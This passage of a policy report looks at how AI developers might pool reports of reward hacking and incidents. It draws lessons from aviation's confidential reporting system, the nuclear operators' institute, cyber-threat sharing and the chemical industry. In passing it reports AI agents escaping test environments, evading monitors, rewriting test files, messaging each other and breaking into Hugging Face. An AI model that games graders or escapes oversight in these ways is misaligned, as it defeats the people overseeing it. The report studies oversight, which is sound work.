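If OpenAI meets these deadlines, a closed channel will add little when a finding only describes a pattern, because competitors can read the description within days or weeks. The channel would still be useful for material that OpenAI might delay or leave out, such as unfixed weaknesses, full transcripts and detectors. But the framework is voluntary and applies only to OpenAI. The company says no industry-wide standard exists yet, and it wants to develop more objective disclosure criteria with other developers, researchers, standards bodies and regulators.

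### Sorting tens of thousands of cases

OpenAI could describe six incidents individually, but the backlog is apparently far larger. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 26 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The figure comes from unnamed sources and includes failed as well as successful attempts, along with tests in which a company was deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. Most of the incidents are not known to have caused real-world harm.

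Mills notes that companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so even a small percentage of misbehaviour can produce a count this large. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs in one set of tests, where it could not solve the task any other way. At that rate, 200,000 runs would produce 3,000 attempts.

Sending all of this to competitors would be useless because there would be too much to read. If a pool received 30,000 cases and a reader spent ten minutes on each, reading them once would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work, and every member would have to do the same. Developers struggle even with their own material. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, attributes the slow pace of its disclosures partly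 to the "petabytes of agent activity logs" that staff must understand first.

A pool would therefore need to exchange patterns instead of individual cases, each with a count and one or two good examples. If the 30,000 cases fell into 100 patterns, members would have 100 descriptions to read. This works only if members sort their cases the same way. Mills's sources mention bypassing guardrails, creating message boards, escaping test environments, hijacking websites, self-prompting and evading monitors, and the Hugging Face attack would fit several of these. If one company filed such an attack under message boards and another filed a similar one under escapes, neither would learn that they had the same problem. Organisations that measure cheating, such as UK AISI and Gray Swan, don't agree on how to define it either.

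The most useful entry in a shared form for reporting reward hacking would probably be whether the behaviour earned a higher score in training. If a grader rewarded it, the behaviour is likely to recur, and other developers can look for the flaw that allowed it. A failed attempt is a warning about only one model. The form would also need to record whether testers were trying to provoke the behaviour. Otherwise, a company that tests its models thoroughly would look worse than one that hardly tests them.

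Members would also have to agree on when a case is worth reporting. A threshold based on harm would limit the number of reports, but in the Hugging Face case it would not have triggered a report to competitors until the agents broke in, on 11 July at the earliest. A threshold based on novelty, such as the first time agents in separate runs are seen messaging each other, could have triggered one in May. The first message was a request for a missing file, which would have ranked low on severity.

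A novelty rule also has drawbacks. The host would need expert staff to keep a catalogue of known patterns and decide what counts as new. Members would also report many oddities that turned out not to matter. GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, accepts some of that burden in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, which recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. The paper also recommends that regulators ensure that lessons reach the whole industry, which existing EU rules do not require.

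### Evaluators inside the companies

People could also carry findings between developers. OpenAI announced agreements with four outside evaluators after it signed the White House Accord and shortly after California sued it over the summer's incidents. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on their task, the evaluators may see model checkpoints (saved versions of a model), source code, training data and monitoring systems, and may talk to the engineers responsible.

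METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest RL run, which should give it a view of reward hacking that no competitor has. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch them. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. Goodfire will publish its findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

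An evaluator working inside two developers could spot a problem they share, such as a flawed environment that both bought from the same start-up. METR is well placed to do this because it has already tested models from several companies. According to Mills, Anthropic has also commissioned an outside safety organisation to examine its models.

An evaluator's contract determines how much it may pass on, and the confidentiality terms of OpenAI's agreements do not appear to be public. OpenAI did say in July that METR and Redwood would publish the terms of their work on the Hugging Face incident, so it does not regard such terms as secret in principle. An evaluator that reads a developer's source code and training data has almost certainly agreed not to disclose them, but it could probably publish general findings after the developer had reviewed them. Ownership of tools that the evaluator builds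 on site is a harder question. If METR improved its reward-hacking classifier using OpenAI's transcripts and could then use it at another company, OpenAI's experience would help a competitor without any transcripts being shared. If the contract gave OpenAI ownership of the classifier, METR would keep only what its staff remembered about what to look for.

Evaluators also have reason to be more cautious than their contracts require, because they depend on developers for access. A developer that suspected an evaluator of sharing its methods with a rival could decline to renew the agreement.

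An outside testing firm can spread faults between developers as well as findings. ITPro has linked incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to "misconfigurations" at Irregular, the testing company that worked with Anthropic. Irregular could have warned all its clients as soon as it learned of one faulty setup, without disclosing anything about anyone's models. But nobody noticed the intrusions in Anthropic's three cases until Anthropic searched its records in July, so no warning about them could have gone out before then.

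## Aviation's confidential reporting system and where the comparison fails

On 1 December 1974, Trans World Airlines Flight 514 flew into a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach but landed safely. United warned its own pilots, but not other airlines. The crash helped persuade the US government to set up a confidential reporting system for all of aviation. The Frontier Model Forum now names aviation among the industries whose experience AI developers can draw on.

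### A warning that stayed inside one airline

The most detailed account of the crash of TWA Flight 514 is *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975), by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates accidents. It found that a controller had cleared the flight for its approach 44 nautical miles from the airport without giving a minimum altitude. The captain thought this meant the crew could descend at once to 1,800 feet, which was safe only much closer to the runway. He noticed that his chart gave a minimum of 3,400 feet for a nearby stretch of the route, but decided that it didn't apply to him. The controller expected the crew to follow the chart. The aircraft hit a mountain at about 1,670 feet.

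In October, the other crew had descended to 1,800 feet about 25 miles out, and realised their error only when they reviewed the approach after landing. They reported it through a programme their airline had started that January, which let pilots report mistakes without giving their names or risking punishment. The NTSB didn't name the airline, but NASA's *ASRS*, a history of the reporting system, identifies it as United.

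United also contacted the Dulles control tower, run by the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The airline's representative came away believing that controllers would in future give this clearance about 30 miles out and follow the flights on radar when they had time. United then asked several of its pilots to read the chart, and all read it correctly. It concluded that it did not need to recommend anything to the FAA, and sent its crews a notice reminding them that the words "cleared for approach" generally left them on their own.

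An AI developer could easily reason the same way. If one of its models rewrites a test file and several others don't, the developer may conclude that the problem is specific to that model. Someone who hears from several companies could more easily see that the fault lies in something they all use.

The FAA was also slow to act on warnings, which the NTSB listed among the contributing factors. TWA and the US Air Force had both told the agency that pilots could misinterpret "cleared for the approach". In December 1970, the FAA sent controllers an internal notice telling them to guard against this, but it cancelled the notice less than six months later. Because TWA had raised the concern itself, the company knew that the phrase was ambiguous, yet one of its captains still misread it. A report of a near miss at the same runway would have been much more vivid than a general concern about wording,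 but it would have saved the flight only if it had reached the people in the cockpit. Another crew that received a similar clearance about half an hour before the crash asked the controller for the minimum altitude and landed safely.

### Why NASA receives the reports

The FAA started its own reporting programme in April 1975, and most aviation organisations opposed it. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, traces their distrust to an earlier FAA study of near collisions. People who had supplied information for that study believed the agency had withheld the data from them and had manipulated or left out parts of it. They were also reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could punish them.

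The FAA then asked NASA, the US space and aeronautics agency, to act as an "honest broker". NASA could not punish anyone, and its researchers wanted the reports for their work on human error. The FAA would pay for the system, which NASA would run. Groups representing pilots, controllers and business aviation agreed to recommend it to their members once the database left out the names of airlines and the make and model of aircraft. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened on 15 April 1976, with an advisory committee drawn from the groups whose members would use it.

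### What happens to a report

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* and the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) between them describe how the system works:

1. Anyone involved in aviation can fill in a form, on paper or online. A strip on the form carries the reporter's name and contact details. Airlines can also send NASA copies of reports from their internal programmes.
2. Two analysts read each report within five working days. The analysts include experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics. NASA refers reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, with the names still attached.
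3. If a report describes a hazard, the analysts can remove the identifying details and send an alert to an organisation that is able to fix it, such as the FAA or an airport.
4. An analyst may telephone the reporter to clear up anything the form leaves unclear.
5. NASA sends the strip back to the reporter as a receipt and keeps no copy. It also deletes anything else in the report that could identify the people involved.
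6. The analysts combine reports of the same event and select some for detailed study. They code these under standard categories and add them to a database that anyone can search. NASA destroys the originals.

The system is confidential but not anonymous. In its first three months, about 99% of reporters gave their names, according to Billings, Lauber and colleagues (1976), in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1*. This allowed analysts to telephone them with questions. Eisenbraun cites figures from 1979, when about 16% of reports needed a call and analysts reached about 70% of those reporters. Analysts studying a reward hack would also need to be able to ask questions, because the first description may omit the detail that explains why the grader accepted the hack.

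### The protection from penalties

The FAA offers two protections. It will not use a report to NASA, or information derived from one, in an enforcement action unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. It also waives the penalty for some violations that it discovers in other ways, as long as the person has reported them to NASA. The FAA may still make a formal finding that the person broke a rule, but it imposes no fine and suspends no licence if all of these conditions hold:

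- the violation was inadvertent and not deliberate;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident, or conduct showing that the person lacks the necessary qualifications or competence;
- no FAA enforcement action has found that the person committed another violation in the previous five years;
- the person can prove that they sent NASA a written report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they learned of it or should have done.

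The returned strip supplies that proof. Air traffic controllers fall outside the waiver because they have a separate programme.

Under the original terms, a reporter had to notify NASA within five days, but the protection was more generous because a single report covered everyone involved in the incident. In 1979, FAA head Langhorne Bond proposed ending what he called "blanket immunity" because the agency believed it hindered enforcement. The president of the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) called this "a blow against safety and a return to ignorance", and Bond settled for a compromise. The immunity seems to have had little effect on enforcement early on. Billings and colleagues report that in the first three months the FAA asked NASA 169 times whether someone had filed a report about an incident, and NASA had one on file in only 16 cases.

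A waiver on similar terms might protect an AI developer that reported a flawed grader soon after noticing it, but it would not protect one that knew about the flaw and kept training because the scores looked good. These cases would be harder to tell apart than in a cockpit, where a violation usually happens at a definite moment. Reward hacking can build up over weeks of training, and different teams may notice different parts of it.

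### What the system has achieved

The best early evidence is the response to the alerts. NASA produced 130 alerts from 1,464 reports in the first three months, and by mid-August 1976 it had answers to 108. Billings and colleagues list some action to fix the problem in 70 of those cases. In 19 of the 70, the work was already under way when the alert arrived, so the alert may have prompted the action in the other 51. Recipients found no problem in 15 cases and could not act on another 12 because the information was wrong or insufficient. They were still investigating nine, and the last two were outside the FAA's powers.

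Nearly half of the answered alerts may therefore have led to a change, which is a good result for a new system. Many of the changes were probably modest, judging by more recent examples in the NASA briefing. In 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted marking that crews could miss in bad weather, and an FAA office agreed to correct a chart that contradicted another.

By April 2026 the system had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). This is about one alert for every 280 reports, compared with one for every 11 at the start. Many of the later reports probably describe familiar problems, and some people may file mainly to get the waiver. NASA says the system also contributed to larger changes, including the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars unnecessary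 conversation during critical parts of a flight.

NASA calls the number of accidents the system has prevented "unknowable". According to Eisenbraun, when an advisory committee evaluated the system in 1979, aviation groups named significant benefits, while the FAA's answers about benefits were largely negative. The two sides were in a dispute over immunity at the time, so neither was neutral.

The accident record can't settle the matter either. The AOPA writes that the United States used to have an air disaster every year or so and recently went 15 years without a major crash. It credits better communication between pilots and controllers, and devices that warn a crew when the ground is too close. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the crash of Flight 514 prompted calls for both of those reforms and for confidential reporting. The reforms overlapped and reached most of the industry,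 so there is no obvious comparison group of airlines that had the warning devices but no reporting system. The reforms probably also helped each other, since pilots' reports revealed which procedures were confusing.

### What voluntary reports cannot measure

Reporting is voluntary, and NASA warns that this creates biases that nobody can fully measure. Near collisions may appear to cluster in one area only because pilots there are more aware of the system and more willing to use it. NASA therefore treats the number of reports of a given type as a minimum for the true number of events. Changes in the total number of reports alone don't show whether flying has become safer, because the total also depends on how much people fly. It fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic stopped much of the world's flying, and had recovered to 106,087 by 2023.

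A pool of reward-hacking reports would have the same weakness. It could show that a kind of cheating exists, how it works and perhaps what stops it, but not which company's models cheat most.

Aviation doesn't rely on voluntary reports to answer such questions. The FAA states that filing one does not replace any report that existing rules require. Accidents go to the NTSB, which publishes on a very different scale. The NTSB's *2025 Annual Report to Congress* counts 1,436 investigative reports and 131 new safety recommendations in one year. An AI industry that copied only the confidential channel would lack the institutions that channel depends on.

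### Pooling the airlines' flight data

Aviation also has a system closer to what AI developers would need, in which companies supply the information and much of it comes from instruments instead of people's accounts. Many airlines routinely analyse the speed, altitude and other readings that their aircraft record, to find where crews fly outside normal limits. A 2001 US Department of Transportation rule prevents the FAA from using data from an approved programme of this kind against the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. The rule also requires participating airlines to give the FAA combined data for monitoring safety trends.

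In 2007, the FAA and the industry began to pool such data across airlines in a programme called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS). MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, hosts it. A board of government and industry members oversees the programme and what its analysts study. The analysts report combined results without the airlines' names. An airline can compare its rate of unstable landing approaches, for example, with the whole group's, but it can't look up a competitor's.

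The equivalent for reward hacking would be a host that gave every developer the same detector to run over its training records. Each developer would return the number of attempts it checked and the number flagged, and the host would send all of them a combined rate. OpenAI ran METR's classifier on its own past queries under an arrangement with METR, which suggests that this is practical. The detector would cover whole training runs, so it could produce a rate, which voluntary reports can't provide because they include only the cases that somebody chose to report.

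Averaging protects members' confidentiality less in a small group, though. If six developers report rates that average 20%, one whose own rate is 2% can subtract it from the total of 120 and learn that the other five average 23.6%. If only two developers took part, each would learn the other's rate. Public comparisons such as Gray Swan's would help members guess who was responsible for a high average. The host could publish broad ranges, or tell each member only whether it was above or below the middle of the group, but the results would then be less useful.

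Measurements of cheating are also harder to compare than those in aviation. An altitude means the same thing in every aircraft, but a cheating rate depends on the tasks, the definition of cheating and the detector. A detector that works on one company's models may miss cheating by another's, so a developer whose model hides its cheating well could honestly report a low rate.

### Fear of punishment and fear of competitors

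Singapore has already made an AI proposal modelled on aviation's methods, which the later section on the law covers, so how well those methods suit AI matters in practice. The most important difference is probably what the people holding the information fear. Pilots feared punishment by the regulator, and the FAA could remove that fear by promising not to punish them. A developer that shares a training fix with its rivals mainly fears losing business to them, and no regulator can remove that fear with a similar promise.

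In the worked example from the section on theory, the competitive loss from sharing a finding was 5. The loss is close to zero for an airline that warns others about an ambiguous clearance, because the warning doesn't give a rival faster aircraft or cheaper tickets. The airline may even gain, since a crash at any airline can frighten passengers away from flying.

Aviation's alerts also tend to concern things that many airlines share. Of the 1,556 alerts that NASA lists by subject for the ten years to 2023, the largest group, 389, dealt with the condition and maintenance of airports. When an airport repairs its runway, every airline that lands there benefits, whereas a training environment usually belongs to one developer, which repairs it for its own use.

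But AI developers do share some things, including public benchmarks, environments that start-ups sell to several of them, and outside testing firms such as Irregular. A host could handle flaws in these much as NASA handles a faulty chart. It would send the owner a report without the finder's name, and the owner would repair the flaw for every customer. This would still help the finder's rivals, but customers already depend on the start-up for repairs, so the finder could not have kept most of that advantage for long.

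### Reports from staff or from companies

A pilot can report to NASA without an employer's permission, and has a personal reason to do so because the waiver helps protect their licence. An engineer who discovers that a model has been cheating has no licence to protect. The discovery also belongs to the company, and the engineer has probably signed an agreement not to disclose it.

However, aviation also has channels for companies. The FAA's *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2009) lets airlines and manufacturers report their own apparent violations. Many airlines also have a joint programme in which a committee reviews reports filed by staff. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, the committee includes the FAA, the employer and the union or another employee representative. If its members agree to accept a report, the FAA generally takes no action against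 the person who filed it, and the committee usually works out how to correct the problem.

An AI developer could set up something similar, with an engineer filing the report and a committee of company and host staff deciding what to pass on. OpenAI's framework already lets any employee flag a suspected case inside the company. The company's veto would be the weak point. NASA warns that organisations with internal reporting systems may suppress information that makes them look bad or puts them at a competitive disadvantage. But without a veto, few developers would let their staff take part. As a compromise, staff could submit descriptions of patterns freely, since these reveal the least, while the company controlled transcripts, environments and fixes.

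### Anonymity among six companies

NASA can keep a pilot anonymous among the many thousands of people who fly, and it can remove an airline's name without making the report useless. The details that matter, such as the runway, the chart and the wording of a clearance, usually do little to identify the pilot. In a report of reward hacking, the useful details are often the identifying ones. The file layout, the agent's tools and the way the grader failed could all point to a particular company. Even without those details, a reader at one Forum member would have only five other companies to consider.

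A host could wait to release a pattern until two or more companies had reported it. This would protect the companies and show that the pattern wasn't limited to one of them. But it would delay warnings about a new danger for as long as only one company had noticed it. Under such a rule, the host would not have released United's near miss until Flight 514 crashed.

A larger group would be a better solution because each report would have many possible sources. An outside host could also accept reports from environment start-ups, testing firms, universities and developers outside the Forum, as the SAFE proposal from Nvidia's alliance might. But a company may be less willing to share with 120 organisations than with five, particularly if it worries about who will use the information rather than about embarrassment.

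Anonymity may matter less than the comparison suggests. Anthropic and OpenAI have published unflattering findings under their own names, and nearly all of the early reporters to NASA gave it their names. The Forum's members might accept its staff knowing who sent a report, as long as competitors didn't. The staff would also need to know who sent each report to tell whether members were contributing, which is important for keeping an exchange going, as discussed in the section on theory.

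### Who pays the host

The Forum's members fund it, so the companies that filed reports would also fund the host that handled them. NASA's system gets its money from the FAA, not from the people who report.

The FAA pays for the system but has a stake in what is reported. Reporters feared the FAA, and many of their complaints concern its own air traffic control. NASA protects reporters by controlling the names and removing them before it passes anything to the FAA. The FAA states that there has been no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management. The Forum could separate its staff from its members in the same way, so that the companies paying for the system never see who wrote each report.

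This would prevent leaks, but the greater danger may be that the host publishes too little. A host that depends on six companies might hesitate to issue an alert that embarrassed one of them, or to tell the public that a member had stopped contributing. However, companies may well be franker with a body they control. The FAA's own programme failed in 1975 because reporters distrusted the organisation running it. A member-funded host is therefore likely to learn more than a government one but publish less of it.

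Public funding also carries risks. In 2025, Wiles's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* addressed worries that the US government might cut NASA's reporting system, although officials had described the review as routine. Funding the host through both company fees and a public grant, so that neither side could close it alone, might be safer than relying on one source.

### Agreed categories

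NASA's analysts sort reports into an established set of categories, while the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that the categories for frontier AI risks are still developing. Organisations that measure reward hacking don't agree on what counts as an instance of it.

Aviation didn't have agreed terms at the start either, which weakens this objection. Flight 514 crashed partly because pilots and controllers understood the same words differently. The NTSB found that the controllers' handbook didn't define "radar arrival", a term that determined whether a flight would receive an altitude limit. It called for a common dictionary of air traffic terms. NASA's system opened before its computer database for sorting and counting reports was ready. Staff read the reports themselves, kept them in manual files and still produced 130 alerts in three months.

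An AI host could likewise begin with plain descriptions and have experienced analysts identify similar cases. The number of cases could be manageable, since NASA receives about 100,000 reports a year, more than the tens of thousands of AI incidents that Mills reported, and its analysts read each one for everyone. But the host would need people who understand both training and reward hacking well enough to recognise the same hack in different settings, and the developers employ most of them.

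### The missing investigator

AI has no counterpart to the NTSB, a standing body that investigates serious accidents whether or not the company involved consents. METR and Redwood Research produced an independent analysis after the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI had agreed to give them access. A company that refused might still face a lawsuit or a criminal inquiry, but these would aim to establish liability, so its lawyers would have a strong reason to release as little as possible.

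Contracts can partly fill the gap. A developer could agree in advance that a named outside organisation would investigate any serious incident, with access to the relevant records and the right to publish, so that the developer couldn't choose the investigator or set the terms afterwards. The evaluators whom OpenAI has since brought in would be natural candidates. A government body would be stronger, because it could also investigate developers that had signed no such contract.

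An investigator would help a voluntary exchange as well as the public. The NTSB learned about the October near miss because it looked beyond TWA and asked what others had known about that approach. METR and Redwood examined the behaviour of one company's agents, and nobody had the standing job of finding out whether another developer had seen the same behaviour months before and kept it to itself.

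## Evidence from nuclear power, cybersecurity and chemicals

A pool of reward-hacking findings would depend on companies, whereas aviation's confidential system depends mostly on reports from individuals. Companies in at least three other industries have tried to share safety knowledge or regulate one another. US nuclear operators set up a body that inspects all their plants, US companies exchange data about cyber attacks under a 2015 law, and chemical manufacturers adopted a common safety and environmental programme. Of the three, the nuclear body has the strongest record, but its members also had the least to lose by helping one another.

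### The warning that did not reach Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from the reactor. The operators didn't realise what was happening, and part of the reactor core melted. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that valves of this type had already stuck open nine times at plants with reactors from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The company had not told its customers about these failures or drawn attention to them when it trained operators.

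An incident in September 1977 at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, foreshadowed several aspects of the Three Mile Island accident. Thirteen months before the accident, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor manufacturer, warned that operators needed more precise instructions. The Commission concluded that this warning could have prevented the accident, but it "fell between the cracks". In April 1978, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company, sent Babcock & Wilcox a report with a similar concern. The manufacturer took nine months to respond and never passed the concern on to the companies that ran its reactors.

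Babcock & Wilcox was better placed to spread a warning than United Airlines had been before Flight 514, because it supplied all the plants concerned. A start-up that sells the same training environment to several AI developers is in a similar position. It may learn from one customer that a grader is easy to fool, but telling the others would mean admitting that its product is faulty. The Commission described poor communication and analysis at Babcock & Wilcox rather than deliberate concealment, so a supplier can fail to pass on a warning without trying to hide it.

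A warning might not have helped Three Mile Island much. The analysts who screened reports from other plants had no nuclear background and no instructions for screening them. Reports sometimes took months to reach the right people, and the employee who reviewed them for the training department often took several more months. The department held one two-hour class a year on experience at other plants.

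The same type of valve had also stuck open at Three Mile Island a year before the accident. The company responded by installing a light in the control room, but the light showed only that a signal had gone out to close the valve, not whether the valve had closed. The light added to the confusion during the accident. A developer makes a similar mistake when its grader checks only whether the tests pass, not whether the bug is gone.

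An AI developer that received a rival's warning would need staff who could understand it and a quick way to get it to the engineers who build environments. The Forum's public documents do not describe how members handle what they receive.

### How the nuclear operators organised themselves

In December 1979, the US nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit body that deals only with the safe and reliable running of nuclear plants. INPO reviews significant events and sends the lessons to the whole industry, which nobody had done effectively after the incident at the Davis-Besse plant. It also trains staff and sends teams to inspect plants, where they assess staff knowledge, the state of the equipment, the quality of procedures and the effectiveness of management. Taylor and Wolak (2012), in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, report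 more than 1,200 of these inspections between 1980 and 2010, an average of more than 16 per plant.

INPO presents the results of each review to the company's chief executive in front of the company's own managers. Once a year, the chief executives of all member companies meet in a closed session, where INPO's president shows everyone's grades by name, from one (best) to five (worst). In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Rees quotes one chief executive as saying that the experience "hits you right between the eyeballs" and calling the method "management by embarrassment".

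At first, INPO also sent its written evaluations to the whole industry. Rees read dozens of them and concluded that INPO was softening its criticism because the chief executives were nervous about the reports. INPO then began sending each evaluation only to the plant's owner. James Ellis, a later head of INPO, credited this change with more candid discussion of problems. INPO still sends lessons from events to the whole industry. A body for AI developers could likewise give each developer a blunt account of its own reward hacking and give the other members only a description of the pattern.

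INPO can't legally close a plant, but it has put heavy pressure on operators. At Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, INPO found that managers were unwilling to enforce standards, and a year later it still found serious problems. INPO's president wrote a stern letter to the company's chief executive and met him privately, but the next review again found many problems. INPO then formed an industry panel, whose harsh criticism eventually led the board to push the top managers into early retirement. The new managers made the changes, and safety improved.

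INPO achieved this with help from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal safety regulator, which had ordered Peach Bottom to shut down in 1987 after learning that operators slept on duty. Peer pressure probably works better when a regulator can impose harsher consequences.

### Why the operators cooperated

Rees's title comes from a remark by Walter McCarthy, then chief executive of Detroit Edison, who told his fellow executives that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee". Because electricity can be generated in other ways, a serious accident at one nuclear plant could turn the public and government against all nuclear plants. Several European countries decided to abandon nuclear power after the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan.

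Insurance also gives the operators a financial stake in one another's safety. US law requires every reactor operator to contribute if an accident at any plant in the country costs more than that plant's own insurance covers. The operators also own a mutual insurer, which considers INPO's ratings when setting premiums.

Operators also lost little by helping each other. Most US power companies sold electricity in their own territories at regulated prices, so a company with a safer plant took no customers from its neighbours. In the terms of the earlier payoff example, the loss from a rival's accident was large and the competitive loss from sharing was close to zero. AI developers face a much larger competitive loss from sharing, and it is unclear how much one developer's incident harms the others.

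Taylor and Wolak contrast nuclear power with finance, where firms have had less reason to police one another because people regard the sector as essential to the economy. AI may come to resemble finance in this respect if governments decide they can't do without it. The evidence from 2026 is mixed, since California's lawsuit over the summer's incidents targets OpenAI, while the White House Accord placed voluntary duties on six companies at once.

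Some nuclear plants later began to sell electricity in wholesale markets, which gives their owners a stronger commercial reason to keep them running. Taylor and Wolak put a plant's variable costs at about $15 per megawatt-hour and average wholesale prices at $50 to $60, but prices in Texas reached $3,000 in the summer of 2011. A 1,000-megawatt plant would earn about $40,000 an hour above its variable costs at a price of $55, and nearly $3 million an hour at $3,000. An owner might be tempted to delay repairing a doubtful component, which Taylor and Wolak presented as a future danger rather than something they had observed. Nuclear operators set up INPO and learned to trust it before this temptation existed, whereas AI developers would have to build trust while competing hard.

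### How strong the evidence for INPO is

By most measures, US nuclear plants improved greatly after 1979. They produced less than half their maximum possible output in the early 1970s and about 91% in 2010. A 1996 study by David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell found that the risk of an unplanned shutdown fell after Three Mile Island, and fell most at the plants where it had been highest. INPO's own index of plant performance almost doubled between 1995 and 2004.

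However, INPO covers the entire industry, so there are no similar US plants outside it to compare with its members. Taylor and Wolak list other changes that probably helped, including new oversight by the regulator, mergers that put more plants under experienced operators, and pricing schemes that rewarded high output. Output is also an imperfect measure of safety, since an owner can raise it by running a plant that should be shut down. The events at Peach Bottom are better evidence of INPO's effect because they show how the pressure worked, but they concern only one plant.

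### Sharing data on cyber attacks

Companies in several industries warn one another about cyber attacks through Information Sharing and Analysis Centers, which the economists in the section on theory had in mind. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 added legal protection for companies that share such data, including an antitrust exemption. It also required the Department of Homeland Security to set up a way to receive the data, and in 2016 the department created a free system called Automated Indicator Sharing. Participants can use it to exchange technical signs of an attack, such as an internet address a hacker has used, and ways to block attacks.

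The figures below come from *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), an audit by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general. Participants in the sharing include federal agencies, companies and other non-federal organisations.

| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
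| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The system relied heavily on a few contributors. Most of the fall in 2022 happened because one federal participant, which had shared about nine million items, stopped sharing. The recovery in 2024 came mainly from one cybersecurity company, which joined in March and supplied 89% of the collection open to all participants. Without that company, the 2024 total would have been at most about 2.3 million.

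The number of participants matters less than how many of them contribute useful information. DHS OIG (2022) found that CISA had made limited progress in improving the overall quality of the information in 2019 and 2020, although participation was growing. An inspector general's report quoted by SC Magazine identified the small number of participants who shared information as the "primary impediment" to better data. Anyone who signed the terms of use could receive the main collection, so a company had little to lose by contributing nothing. This resembles the free riding in Gordon and colleagues' model, although some participants may have had little to report.

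For the 2025 audit, the inspector general asked 135 participants for their views, and only ten replied. All ten were private organisations, and those interviewed found the system useful. They were probably more satisfied than the participants who didn't reply. The system costs about $1 million a month to run, or more than $100,000 a year for each participant in 2024.

An indicator, such as a hacker's internet address, is much easier to share than a repaired grader because it reveals almost nothing about the company that reports it and doesn't improve a rival's product. Yet few participants contributed much, so ease of sharing isn't enough. Large quantities of automatic data can also be hard to use. In his testimony, Meserole urged that channels for frontier AI favour meaningful, actionable information over volume, and the experience with indicators supports this.

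These audits cover only the federal system, so they don't show how well the industry's own sharing centres work. The Forum also has only six companies, while the federal system has 105 participants, so a Forum member that never contributed would be easier to notice.

The 2015 law had a ten-year limit. It has lapsed twice (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). The latest short-term extension lasts until 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026), and that deadline still stood on 23 November. The House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would extend the law through 2035, and 35 business associations have written to Congress urging it to keep that provision (MeriTalk, *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, 2026). In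 the Senate, Rand Paul, who chairs the Homeland Security committee, wants any long-term renewal to include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

Participation in the federal system fell by half between 2020 and 2021, while the law was in force. The business associations may be right that companies need this legal certainty to share quickly, but legal protection only removes one reason to withhold information and doesn't give anyone a reason to contribute.

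### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of chemical companies everywhere. The main US trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, later adopted a programme called Responsible Care and required all its members to take part. Members promised to follow codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution and accidents. In the programme's first decade, the association did not require outside inspection of members' plants and had no effective penalty for members that broke their promises.

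The best-known test of the programme is *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), by Andrew King and Michael Lenox. They compared members' plants with those of non-members from 1987 to 1996, using the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which US plants must report their emissions of listed chemicals. After weighting emissions by toxicity and adjusting for each plant's size and line of business, they found no sign that members' plants improved faster, and some evidence that they improved more slowly. King and Lenox attributed this to the lack of sanctions, which let a company benefit from the programme's good name without doing the work.

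Companies that join such a programme may differ from those that stay out in ways that also affect pollution. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this in a 2013 study of plants from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme, a worse result than King and Lenox's. But in a companion study, they estimated that membership cut accidents by more than two-thirds.

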